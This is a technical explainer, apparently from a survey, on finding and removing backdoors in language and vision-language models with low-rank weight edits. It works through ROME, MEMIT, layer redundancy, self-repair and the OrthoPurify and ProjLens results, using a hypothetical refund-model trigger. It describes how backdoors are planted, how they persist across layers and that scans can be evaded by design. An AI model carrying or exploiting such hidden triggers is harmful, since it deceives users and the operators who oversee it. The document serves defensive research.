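For keys of length one with overlap ρ, the size of the careful edit is 1/√(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If "copper heron" changed the key of a refund request only slightly, the overlap could be 0.99. The careful edit would still spare the sampled requests, but only by amplifying a small difference 7.1 times. A rare kind of request that the sample missed could then receive several times the intended correction. The edit would also amplify errors in the trigger's key, so an error of 0.05 along the amplified direction would change the correction by about 35%.

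### When some damage is unavoidable

If the trigger's key is a weighted sum of ordinary keys, no edit can correct the trigger's output without also changing the output for at least one ordinary key. Because the memory is linear, the trigger's output is the same weighted sum of the ordinary outputs, so an edit that preserves all of those also preserves the trigger's output. This is true of edits of any rank.

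In a crowded memory, the ordinary keys point in every direction and the condition is always met, but the damage can still be small. With random keys at d = 1,000, the ordinary keys use all directions about equally, so the careful edit is the same as the smallest one. An ordinary output typically receives 1/√1,000, or about 3%, of the correction. The damage from removing a backdoor from a linear memory depends much more on how closely it overlaps with particular inputs that matter than on the number of associations around it.

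A backdoor that adds no payload to ordinary outputs is even easier to remove. Let q be a vector of length one in the payload's direction, and suppose the matrix W writes nothing along q for ordinary keys but writes an amount s for the trigger's key. Then g = Wᵀq/s has a dot product of 1 with the trigger's key and 0 with every ordinary key. Using this g to remove the payload turns the general formula into W − qqᵀW, the projection edit that stops the matrix from writing along q. So whenever a linear memory returns the payload for the trigger and none of it for ordinary inputs, a rank-one edit can remove the payload without changing the outputs for those inputs. If ordinary outputs contain up to 5% as much payload as the triggered output, the edit changes each of them by at most 5% of the triggered payload's size.

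The shop's refund model may not meet this condition, since its legitimate approvals may use the same output direction as the backdoor. In that case, the defender has to distinguish legitimate approvals from backdoored ones by their keys, so the result again depends on how much the keys overlap.

### The ROME editing method

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the fact-editing method of Meng and colleagues, uses the careful formula. They derive it by assuming that W is already a least-squares fit to its stored associations, then finding the matrix that best fits those associations while returning the new value for the new key. They estimate C from keys sampled from Wikipedia text.

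Finding the key and the value takes most of the work. To get the key for "Space Needle", Meng and colleagues run the model on the name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and average the vectors that enter the matrix at the name's last token. To get the value, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing. The formula then inserts the pair in a single step.

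Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one essentially every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. To measure collateral damage, they asked about related subjects whose answers should not have changed, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The correct answer was the more probable one in 78.1% of these cases before editing and 75.4% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the new fact reduced the figure to 40.4%. On the larger GPT-J, ROME lowered it from 83.0% to 78.9%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 10.3%. Fifteen volunteers also found damage that these tests did not measure. They judged text from ROME-edited models to be somewhat less fluent than text from models that had undergone a constrained form of fine-tuning.

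For a backdoor, the defender would use the trigger's key and replace the payload with the output for the same input without the trigger. The results on facts suggest that the linear formula works well enough inside a real network for this to be worth trying. They are weaker evidence of where the original fact was stored, because the formula can make any matrix return any output. An edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris may have overwritten "Seattle" in that matrix, or may have written "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh a "Seattle" stored elsewhere.

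*Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models* (2022) applies the same kind of edit to translation errors rather than facts, for example to correct a model that had turned yards into metres. It notes that rank-one editing could in principle change any linear step in a transformer, including those in attention as well as in feed-forward layers.

### The rank that several triggers need

A matrix may respond to several triggers. Call their keys k₁ to kₘ and the corrections they need e₁ to eₘ. An edit E, added to W, deals with all of them if Ekᵢ = −eᵢ for every i. A matrix of rank r can only produce outputs within a space of r dimensions, and all the corrections have to lie in that space. Therefore

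rank of E ≥ number of dimensions that the corrections span

The bound is also achievable if no trigger key is a weighted sum of the others. Each key kᵢ then has a vector gᵢ whose dot product is 1 with kᵢ and 0 with every other trigger key. Subtracting every eᵢgᵢᵀ corrects every trigger, and the output of this edit always lies in the span of the corrections.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of triggers. Suppose a hundred phrases all make the shop's model approve refunds by pushing along one direction p. Every correction is then a multiple of p, so the sum of the hundred terms is a single column times a single row, and one rank-one edit removes the payload for all hundred. If some phrases make the model approve refunds, others make it reveal a stranger's address, and others make it answer in German, the corrections probably span three dimensions, and the edit then needs a rank of at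 least three.

The required rank also depends on what the defender tries to remove. Each of the hundred triggered outputs contains the shared payload plus its own interference. Removing only the payload takes a rank-one edit, but setting every output to zero generally takes rank 100 because the interference differs from one output to the next. A defender who blocks the trigger keys one at a time could therefore conclude that the backdoor is high-rank, even though blocking the single direction it writes along would have been enough to remove the payload.

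A low-rank edit can still cause considerable collateral damage. With a hundred random keys at d = 1,000, the combined g is about ten times as long as it would be for one key, so a typical ordinary output changes by around 0.3 of the payload instead of 0.03. If training stored the backdoor as a hundred outer products with the same value, part of this change is repair, because small overlaps between ordinary inputs and those keys were already adding stray payload of about that size to ordinary outputs, and the edit removes it.

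MEMIT, the successor to ROME, corrects many keys at once and accepts a compromise instead of exact corrections. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes it as a least-squares problem with two groups of terms, one that preserves the old associations and one that asks the new keys to return the new values. Write K₀ for the old keys, K₁ for the new ones and R for the changes that the new outputs need. Minimising the sum of the squared errors gives

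E = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The rank of this edit is at most the number of dimensions R spans, consistent with the bound. In practice, MEMIT spreads the change across several layers.

This protects old associations only on average. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes MEMIT as having no term that explicitly limits its effect on what the model already gets right. AlphaEdit, which the study re-tests, restricts edits to directions in which the sampled ordinary keys have almost no component, much as the careful edit did in two dimensions. Because such a method chooses these directions from a sample, it can preserve only what the sample contains.

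### Unknown keys

All of this assumes that the defender knows the trigger's key. If a matrix stores the payload under k and the defender blocks reading along an estimate of k, a share 1 − ρ² of the payload remains, where ρ is the overlap between k and the estimate. An overlap of 0.9 leaves 19%. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap of around 0.03 and leaves 99.9%. Blocking ten random directions leaves about 99%, and removing half the payload this way would take 500. A low-rank edit made without a good estimate of the key therefore leaves almost all of the payload in place, even though a rank-one edit along the key itself would remove it.

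In a real conversation, the matrix receives the trigger's component added to a component x from the rest of the text. An edit aimed at the trigger's component then scales the correction by 1 + gᵀx instead of exactly 1. The overlap gᵀx also causes collateral damage, so choosing g to spare ordinary inputs makes the removal more consistent across conversations.

### Nonlinear steps and other layers

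As Bietti and colleagues note, a linear memory looks up each vector in a sum separately and adds the results, so it can't store a separate value for the combination. If a matrix received one vector for "copper" and another for "heron", the phrase would return the sum of what the two words return separately, and a question about a copper kettle might set off part of the payload. A backdoor that responds only to the whole phrase needs a nonlinear step before the matrix to turn the combination into its own key, and the defender has to measure the key after that step. Editing with the vectors for the separate words would disrupt questions about copper kettles and might miss the backdoor.

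The formula gives the amount of payload the matrix writes, but the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the nonlinear steps after the matrix, so a partial fall in payload may not cause a similar fall in ASR. An edit that removes half the payload could leave ASR near 100% if the rest of the network needs only a small payload to approve a refund. If the original payload was only just strong enough, removing a tenth of it could bring ASR close to zero.

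The proof covers only one matrix. If another layer writes the same payload, the model can still approve the refund after a perfect edit to that matrix.

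## When several layers carry the same backdoor

Trained models seem to spread backdoors over several layers, so a backdoor can survive a perfect edit to one layer. In small models that Khilar backdoored, the backdoor still worked after any four neighbouring layers were reset. But stopping the first six layers from reading one word of the trigger usually disabled it.

### Two layers that can each do the job

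Suppose layers 5 and 9 of the refund model both store the backdoor. When the input contains "copper heron", each layer writes 3 units of payload into the residual stream, and the model approves the refund if the total is above 2.

| Edit | Layer 5 writes | Layer 9 writes | Total | Refund approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Remove the association from layer 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
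| Remove the association from layer 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Remove it from both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Make layer 9 write −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | No |

An edit that removes only what layer 5 writes can't remove the backdoor, whatever the edit's rank, because layer 9 writes enough of the payload by itself. An experimenter who disables one layer at a time will find that neither is necessary, and might wrongly conclude that the backdoor is somewhere else. Rank-one edits to both layers remove the backdoor. Kim and colleagues' removal method guards against missing a layer by editing 23 neighbouring layers.

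The last row shows that a single rank-one edit can succeed if it cancels the other layer's output. The edit uses the same formula as before with a different target output. But the cancellation is exact only when layer 5 writes 3. If some other request makes layer 5 write 6, then 3 units are left over and the refund goes through. The edit also leaves the association in layer 5 in place, so the backdoor could return if later training weakened the −3.

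Layers can also depend on one another. If layers 5 and 9 both respond to a "copper heron is present" signal that layer 2 writes, one edit to layer 2 disables both copies of the backdoor. A defender therefore needs to know how many copies there are and whether they share an earlier step.

### Reading a trigger from the weight change

Khilar's main experiments used capital-city models with 355 to 494 million parameters, backdoored to agree with the user's wrong answer when the trigger was present. In the training data, 12.5% of the prompts began with the trigger. Others began with decoys that shared a word with the trigger, and these prompts had honest answers. The decoys for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", so neither word alone was enough to set off the backdoor. Khilar retrained every weight except the token embeddings, so the backdoor had to be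 stored in the layers.

Training a model to respond to a trigger word must change some of the matrices that take that word as input. To find the word, Khilar takes the vector that each vocabulary token produces at a given layer of the trusted base model, multiplies it by the weight change, and measures the length of the result. A long result means that fine-tuning strongly changed the layer's response to that token.

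These raw lengths are misleading because all fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change the same directions. The tokens' scores in two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trained a handful of clean models and expressed each token's score as a number of standard deviations above the clean average. Khilar tried both the raw and corrected scores on three triggers, and found all three with the corrected score but none with the raw score.

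The scan covers the matrices that layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 use to read the residual stream, and it returns the highest-scoring token made of letters. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger". The 14 successes out of 14 mentioned in the first section were in eight SmolLM2 models and six GPT-2 models, with trigger phrases that Khilar invented after finalizing the scoring method. The scan also succeeded on six Qwen models, but Khilar left them out of the count because Qwen models had learned the task poorly. Someone who knows how the scan works can train a backdoor whose trigger the scan fails to find.

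### Resetting the weights and blocking the word

Resetting all the scanned matrices, where the changes that revealed the trigger were found, left the attack success rate (ASR) at 97%, as the first section described. The scan skips the odd-numbered layers and every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so resetting only the matrices it covers leaves much of the fine-tuning in place.

Larger resets also failed until they covered many layers. Khilar found that resetting four neighbouring layers didn't remove the backdoor, wherever in the network those layers were. When Khilar reset layers cumulatively, removing the backdoor took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If eight layers each wrote 1 unit of payload and the backdoor needed more than 2 units to work, resetting any four layers would leave 4 units. A defender would have to reset at least six.

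The trace in the weights can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked the trigger first. The scan shows what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, so it may not locate the weights that produce the payload.

Khilar's other edit, a projection, made a rank-one change to each matrix in layers 0 to 5 so that it no longer read along the direction of the token the scan had found. On 17 models built while developing the method, mean ASR fell from 100% to 14%. Mean clean accuracy fell from 87% to 82%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by about 1%. Projecting over layers 0 to 3 or 0 to 8 also gave an ASR of 14%. A rank-one projection in each of four layers therefore removed most of the backdoor's effect, which a full reset of four layers had failed to do, although the two tests may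 have used different models.

The two results are compatible because the edits remove different things. "Ledger" is an ordinary English word, and the base model could read it before anyone added a backdoor. Suppose the early layers originally wrote a signal of strength 1 for the word. Fine-tuning raised this to 1.5 and taught later layers to write the payload whenever the signal was above 0.5:

| Edit to the early layers | Signal for "ledger" | Payload? |
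|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Yes |
| Reset to the original weights | 1 | Yes |
| Stop them reading the word | 0 | No |

A reset removes only what fine-tuning added to those layers, so the later layers can still use what the original weights write. A projection also removes the original weights' response. This explanation is an inference from the results, and it assumes that the later layers depend on what the early layers compute from the word. The later layers could instead read the word's own vector directly, because it continues up the residual stream past layer 5, but presumably they don't, since the projection works.

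### What the average of 14% hides

The 14% is an average over many models where the edit worked almost completely and a few where it failed. The means and spreads for each trigger imply that it failed completely on two models, and in both the scan had picked a word that was not part of the trigger. It picked "phase", which appeared only in a decoy, for one model and "capital" for the other. The model edited on "capital" then got almost every ordinary question wrong, as one would expect when the questions are about capitals and the model can no longer process that word. On the 15 models where the scan picked a word from the trigger, mean ASR was about 2%.

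The choice of word to block matters even within one trigger. For "Zenith protocol:", blocking "protocol" worked, but blocking "Zen" left the trigger working and damaged ordinary answers, because the direction for "Zen" overlaps with those of common tokens. When Khilar blocked more words by projecting out the scan's top three tokens instead of one, ASR rose from 14% to 30% and clean accuracy fell to 61%. A model that can't process the question properly may repeat the answer the user suggested, which counts as a successful attack.

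As a control, Khilar blocked a random token instead, and mean ASR fell to 65%, so an edit unrelated to the trigger stopped about a third of the attacks. Without such a control, researchers could mistake the effect of general disruption for that of a targeted edit. The random edit also raised perplexity by 23%, although blocking a different random token in a later test raised it by only 3.6%.

Two other methods did worse. Training for one more epoch on clean data left ASR at 99%. Subtracting a general "agree with the user" direction from the weights lowered ASR to 3% but also lowered clean accuracy by 20 points, because it suppressed the payload on all inputs instead of only those with the trigger.

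A much simpler defence did as well as the projection. On six further triggers, Khilar deleted the recovered token from the prompt before passing it to the model. Mean ASR fell to 5% with this filter and 10% with the edit, while clean accuracy was 88% with the filter and 86% with the edit. The edit's one advantage is that it is saved in the weights, whereas everyone who runs the model would have to apply the filter. The shop runs its own help desk, so the filter would be enough.

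### Early recognition in larger models

Larger models also seem to recognise triggers in their early layers. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that one three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French and another to German.

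Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on a fake trigger, copied in vectors from a run with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. The trigger's effect formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way up the network. In a 32-layer model, those are layers 2 to 8, roughly where Khilar's resets began to work.

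They then ranked attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, by their influence on the output language, once for the trigger and once for ordinary French or German text. Three to six heads appeared in the top ten of both rankings, depending on the model and the language. Disabling these shared heads made the models worse at predicting German both with and without the trigger, so a defender who disabled them to stop the trigger could damage the model's ordinary German. For French, the two larger models showed no clear effect, perhaps because their training data contained so much French.

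Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. About ten attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information from the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. The signal then passed through the middle layers, and the feed-forward part of the last layer, which accounted for about 63% of the effect, turned it into French.

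Many heads helped read the trigger, but their outputs all met at one position. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the vector at that position in any single layer, the trigger stopped working. They found no parallel route through other positions. But the model also predicts its next word from that position, so corrupting it could turn the output into nonsense. A weight edit also can't target a single position, because a layer applies the same matrices to every token. To use this bottleneck, a defender would have to find a direction there that is specific to the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues leave open whether the trigger's direction can be separated from that of ordinary French.

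These studies cover one family of models and one type of payload, but early layers also mattered in earlier work on other backdoors. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) studied models that switched to toxic language and found that early feed-forward layers, together with the embeddings, mattered most.

### How many attention heads a backdoor needs

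Disabling the parts that seem to carry a backdoor, one after another, directly tests how widely it is spread. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, did this with attention heads in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have roughly 1,000 and 800 of them. They used LoRA to plant three kinds of backdoor, which made the models mislabel news stories, refuse every request, or comply with harmful requests. To rank the heads, they replaced each one's output on a clean input with its average output on triggered inputs, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the backdoored response became. They then disabled the top-ranked heads on triggered inputs.

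The last column of the table shows a different intervention. Yu and colleagues summed the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads and subtracted the resulting vector from the residual stream at the single layer where this worked best.

| Model and backdoor | ASR before | 8 heads disabled | 16 heads disabled | 32 heads disabled | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mislabelling | 100% | 95% | 29% | 10% | 2% |
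| Llama, refusal | 100% | 99% | 98% | 70% | 5% |
| Llama, harmful requests | 76% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, mislabelling | 92% | 85% | 60% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100% | 88% | 82% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen, harmful requests | 79% | 77% | 67% | 54% | 56% |

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, disabling about 3% of heads cut ASR by more than 90% for only two of the six backdoors, though their summary presents this as the overall result. For four of the six, disabling eight heads removed less than a tenth of the ASR, and the refusal backdoors mostly survived when 32 heads were disabled. All six backdoors came from rank-16 LoRA updates, so a low-rank change to each weight matrix doesn't confine a backdoor to a few heads.

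The single vector did better than disabling 32 heads in five of the six cases, and much better against the refusal backdoors. Disabling a head removes only that head's output, while subtracting the whole sum at one layer can also cancel payload from other parts of the network, much as the −3 did in the two-layer example. The subtraction changes the model's activity while it runs, not its weights, but its success suggests that many heads push in a similar direction. If so, low-rank edits that block this direction in many layers should work better than edits that remove individual heads.

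### Finding a location and choosing where to edit

For facts, the best place to edit is not the place where the model stores them. If the same is true of backdoors, the work on locating them is less useful. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing to 652 facts that the model GPT-J could recall. Meng and colleagues had used this method to decide where to apply ROME. It adds noise to the name in a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original vectors around one layer and measures how far the answer recovers. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually target.

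Hase and colleagues then used ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the fact's traced location explained only another 0.1%. At layer 6, the standard choice, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, which is closer to removing a backdoor. Across all their editing tasks and methods, traced location explained at most another 3.2%.

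They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. ROME reached at least 96% of the maximum possible change at every layer they tested except the last. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

A later paper, Wang and Veitch's *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), suggests that successful edits are even weaker evidence of location. Wang and Veitch tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. An established method selects 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the ones that encode truthfulness and adds a fixed vector to their outputs. This worked far better on those heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random and found five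 where an edit worked as well as fine-tuning across the whole model.

This affects how to read the main result suggesting that low-rank edits can remove a backdoor. In *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) used activation patching and a measure of how sensitive the model is to each weight to find the modules that pass on a trigger's effect. They then applied low-rank repairs to only the most influential modules. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this substantially reduced malicious responses and preserved normal behaviour, whether the trigger came at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. They conclude that repairing only part of a model can remove a backdoor.

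Their result is good evidence that a defender doesn't always have to edit the whole network, but weaker evidence that the backdoor was only in the modules they repaired, because a repair can also override copies elsewhere. Comparing their repair with equally well-trained repairs to random modules, as Wang and Veitch did for truthfulness, would help show whether the backdoor was confined to those modules.

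The shop may not care whether an edit erases the backdoor or overrides it, as long as refunds follow the policy. The difference matters if the shop keeps training the model, or if customers can phrase the trigger in ways the edit's designers didn't test.

### Later layers that compensate

In real models, editing one layer can change what later layers contribute, and the later layers sometimes make up for what is missing. The analysis so far has left this out by treating each layer's contribution as fixed when a defender edits another layer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on unrelated prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer, which made up for part of the loss. Some late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the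 answer's score also lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, known as self-repair, when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Possibly 30% of it came from the transformer rescaling its residual stream before producing its output, rather than from other layers taking over. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. A rank-one edit removes much less than a whole head, so it should cause less of this amplification.

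Self-repair can mislead a defender who tests layers before editing them. Suppose layer 5 of the refund model writes 4 units of payload, and layer 9 writes 3 units minus half of what layer 5 writes. In the unedited model, layer 9 writes 1 unit, which is below the threshold of 2, so the defender might ignore it and edit only layer 5. That edit removes layer 5's payload, so layer 9 now writes 3 units and the refund goes through.

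GPT-2 contains a well-studied case of this. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Because the backups are hard to spot in the intact model, they measured how much each head mattered before and after removing the main three, and ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking placed a real backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. A defender could likewise make a first edit, then search again for layers that have become more important.

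Gong and colleagues describe these backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, a later component always responds to the earlier signal in fixed proportion:

contribution = own part + slope × strength of the earlier signal

A component with a negative slope contributes more as the signal weakens. In the refund example, where the full signal counts as 1, layer 9 has an own part of 3 and a slope of −2.

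To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements true or false, and varied the strength of the neurons that carried most of the judgement. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had contributions that clearly changed with this strength, and 52 of those contributions rose as the strength fell. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the range. If backdoors behave this way, a defender can use a partial edit to predict how much later layers would compensate for a full one. For example, if halving layer 5's signal raised layer 9's contribution from 1 to 2, removing the signal altogether should raise it to 3.

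These experiments test ordinary abilities, such as recalling a fact or choosing a name, rather than backdoors. Khilar's projections are indirect evidence that compensation does not always defeat an edit. When the scan picked a word from the trigger, ASR fell almost to zero, which could not have happened if later layers had restored most of the payload. But those edits acted before the model had finished recognising the trigger, so the later layers may have had little left to respond to.

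## Projection edits tested on trained backdoors

The trained backdoors tested so far mostly depend on a few directions, and removing those directions usually disables them. The OrthoPurify method brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 of its main tests, and the NEEDLE method lowered the average ASR from about 99% to 5% or less. In most tests, neither method did much harm to the models' ordinary abilities. But edits of the same rank often failed when they removed other directions. The hardest payload to remove was one that resembled something the model still had to do.

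### Comparing a weight change with a clean one

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues introduce OrthoPurify and test it on models that caption images or answer questions about them. In these models, an encoder turns the image into vectors, a small adapter converts them into vectors that a language model can use, and the language model writes the caption or answer. In the main tests, fine-tuning changed only the adapter. The triggers were visual, such as a patch of noise or a faint cartoon laid over the whole image, and the payload was always the sentence "you have been hacked lol".

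The defender doesn't know the trigger, but has the suspect weights, the original weights from before fine-tuning, and a few clean examples. OrthoPurify takes the ten strongest input-side singular directions of the weight change, ΔW, which are the input directions along which fine-tuning changed the output most. It then fine-tunes the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples and takes the ten strongest directions of the resulting weight change too.

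The next step is to find directions in the suspect set that the clean set lacks. Each set of ten directions spans a subspace, which is the set of all their linear combinations. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the tenth. If the columns of S and C hold the suspect and clean directions, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of SᵀC. An angle near 0° indicates a direction shared by both weight changes, and an angle near 90° indicates one present only in the suspect change.

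Comparing the singular directions one at a time could miss the backdoor. Suppose each subspace has two dimensions, and the clean one is the plane of the first two axes. The suspect subspace is spanned by (1, 0, 0), which is harmless, and (0, 0.17, 0.98), which responds to the trigger. If the two have equal singular values, the singular directions could also be the blends (0.71, 0.12, 0.70) and (0.71, −0.12, −0.70). Each blend is 44° from the clean plane, so neither stands out. The principal angles between the subspaces, however, are 0° and 80°, and the suspect vector at 80° is the trigger direction.

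OrthoPurify flags every direction with an angle above 50°, puts the flagged directions into the columns of a matrix D, and computes

W′ = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

The new matrix gives the same output as the original did before fine-tuning for any input along a flagged direction, and keeps the fine-tuned output for any input orthogonal to all the flagged directions. Because the edit undoes fine-tuning only along these few directions, its rank is at most the number of flagged directions.

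Eight training steps are enough because the method needs only the directions of the clean weight change, which settle early. Over a small number of steps T, the weight change is roughly T times the average gradient, plus noise, and the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A standard theorem bounds the error in the ten strongest directions by the noise divided by the gap between the tenth and eleventh singular values. Yang and colleagues found that after two steps, the flagged directions already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those from a fully trained clean model.

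### OrthoPurify's results

When Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest directions for each of six attacks with those of a clean weight change, most of the angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. The singular values were almost the same. The backdoor had rotated a few directions without making them stronger, so a defender looking for an unusually strong direction would have found none.

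The main tests covered two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on captioning and question answering. The attack success rate was between 82% and 100% before the edit and 0% after it in every case. Each figure comes from 512 images, so the true rate after the edit is unlikely to be above about 0.6%. The score on clean images rose in 15 of the 24 cases and fell in nine. The largest drop in question answering was from 70.2% to 61.4%.

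Because every image must pass through the narrow adapter, backdoors there might be unusually easy to remove. Yang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of a LLaVA model and applied the same procedure to each matrix. ASR fell from 100% to 0% for both attacks tested, and the captions scored slightly higher than before. When the backdoor was in the image encoder alone, ASR fell from 97% to 7%, while a clean model had a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

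When Yang and colleagues compared only the three strongest directions, several of the four attacks in that test kept a high ASR. With ten or more, all four fell to 0%. Three were too few because the flagged directions held only 3% to 15% of the weight change's total squared size. As in the nine-number memory, the directions that mattered weren't necessarily the strongest.

To check that the choice of directions mattered, the researchers tried two other edits that removed the same number of directions. One removed directions picked at random from the suspect model's ten, and the other removed those closest to the clean subspace. The table gives the ASR on LLaVA captioning after each edit.

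| Attack | Directions removed | Flagged | Random, average of five tries | Closest to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (noise patch) | 3 | 0% | 71% | 84% |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 5 | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 4 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| ISSBA (hidden code) | 6 | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| TrojVLM (patch) | 5 | 0% | 60% | 93% |
| VLOOD (patch) | 7 | 0% | 43% | 4% |

The random edits often worked completely or not at all. For TrojVLM, the average and spread imply that three of the five random edits left the attack success rate at 100% and two brought it to 0%. A random choice of five directions out of ten includes any given direction half the time, so this is about what we would expect if removing one particular direction were enough to disable the backdoor. OrthoPurify may therefore remove more directions than it needs to.

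A flagged direction doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because the method also flagged directions in clean fine-tuned models. Removing them improved three of the four scores but lowered LLaVA's question answering from 71.0% to 66.9%. The choice of clean examples also affected caption quality. When Yang and colleagues took them from a different image collection, ASR still fell to 0%, but one model's caption score fell from 121 to 112 instead of rising to 126.

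None of these backdoors was designed to resist OrthoPurify. Yang and colleagues trained other backdoors to resist it, and some survived its default settings. A later section discusses them.

### Directions that the backdoor shares

Removing the flagged directions disabled the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues instead kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the weight change, the attack success rate was also low, so the backdoor also depended on changes that fine-tuning had made for the ordinary task.

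Suppose the model produces the payload when the adapter writes more than 2 units of it. On a triggered image, the flagged directions supply 1.5 units and the ordinary task directions supply 1:

| Part of the weight change kept | Payload written | Backdoor works? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.5 | Yes |
| Everything except the flagged directions | 1 | No |
| Only the flagged directions | 1.5 | No |

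This has the opposite effect to the redundancy in the two-layer refund model. Here the backdoor needs both parts, so a defender can disable it by removing whichever part ordinary behaviour depends on less. The results for WaNet and ISSBA are consistent with this, because removing ordinary directions also disabled those backdoors. But removing ordinary directions lowered both caption scores by about 11 points, while removing the flagged directions changed them by less than 5.

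The backdoor may depend on the ordinary directions without storing any of its payload in them. LLaVA's adapter has two matrices with a nonlinear step between them, so discarding the ordinary changes to the first matrix also alters the keys that reach the second. The backdoor might need those changes only to give the second matrix the right key.

Sharing also means that an edit can leave part of the backdoor in the weights. To test how easily the backdoor could return, Yang and colleagues trained the repaired models on 10 to 500 new poisoned examples. Models repaired with two pruning methods regained a high ASR after as few as 50 examples, while the OrthoPurify models regained it much more slowly. The comparison did not include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it can't show whether the leftover part made the backdoor return faster.

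*ProjLens* (2026) found similar sharing in LLaVA-1.5-7B, again with backdoors confined to the adapter. It tested a simpler edit that uses no clean reference and subtracts the strongest singular directions of the weight change, one matrix at a time. The table shows how well the model then handled triggered images, with its score on clean images for comparison.

| Payload and score | Before the edit | One direction removed from first matrix | One direction removed from second matrix | Clean images |
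|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer (accuracy) | 6% | 21% | 66% | 67% |
| Answering harmful requests (harmless responses) | 29% | 87% | 38% | 99% |
| Describing a different picture (caption score) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Adding a sentence (caption score) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Removing one direction undid the refusals and most of the harmful answers, provided the direction came from the right matrix. For the two captioning payloads, removing even five directions left the score below half its normal level. These scores don't measure the payload directly, so an edit could have removed the payload and still left the captions poor. *ProjLens* concludes that removing one direction is often enough for a substantial repair, and the results support this for two of the four payloads.

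Rebuilding a backdoor took more directions than disabling it. Adding only the strongest direction of each weight change to the clean adapter produced an ASR of 0% for the refusal backdoor. Adding the three strongest directions to both matrices raised it to 75%, compared with 92% for the full weight change. For most payloads, the strongest direction held only about a fifth of the change's squared strength, so the overall weight change again looked unremarkable.

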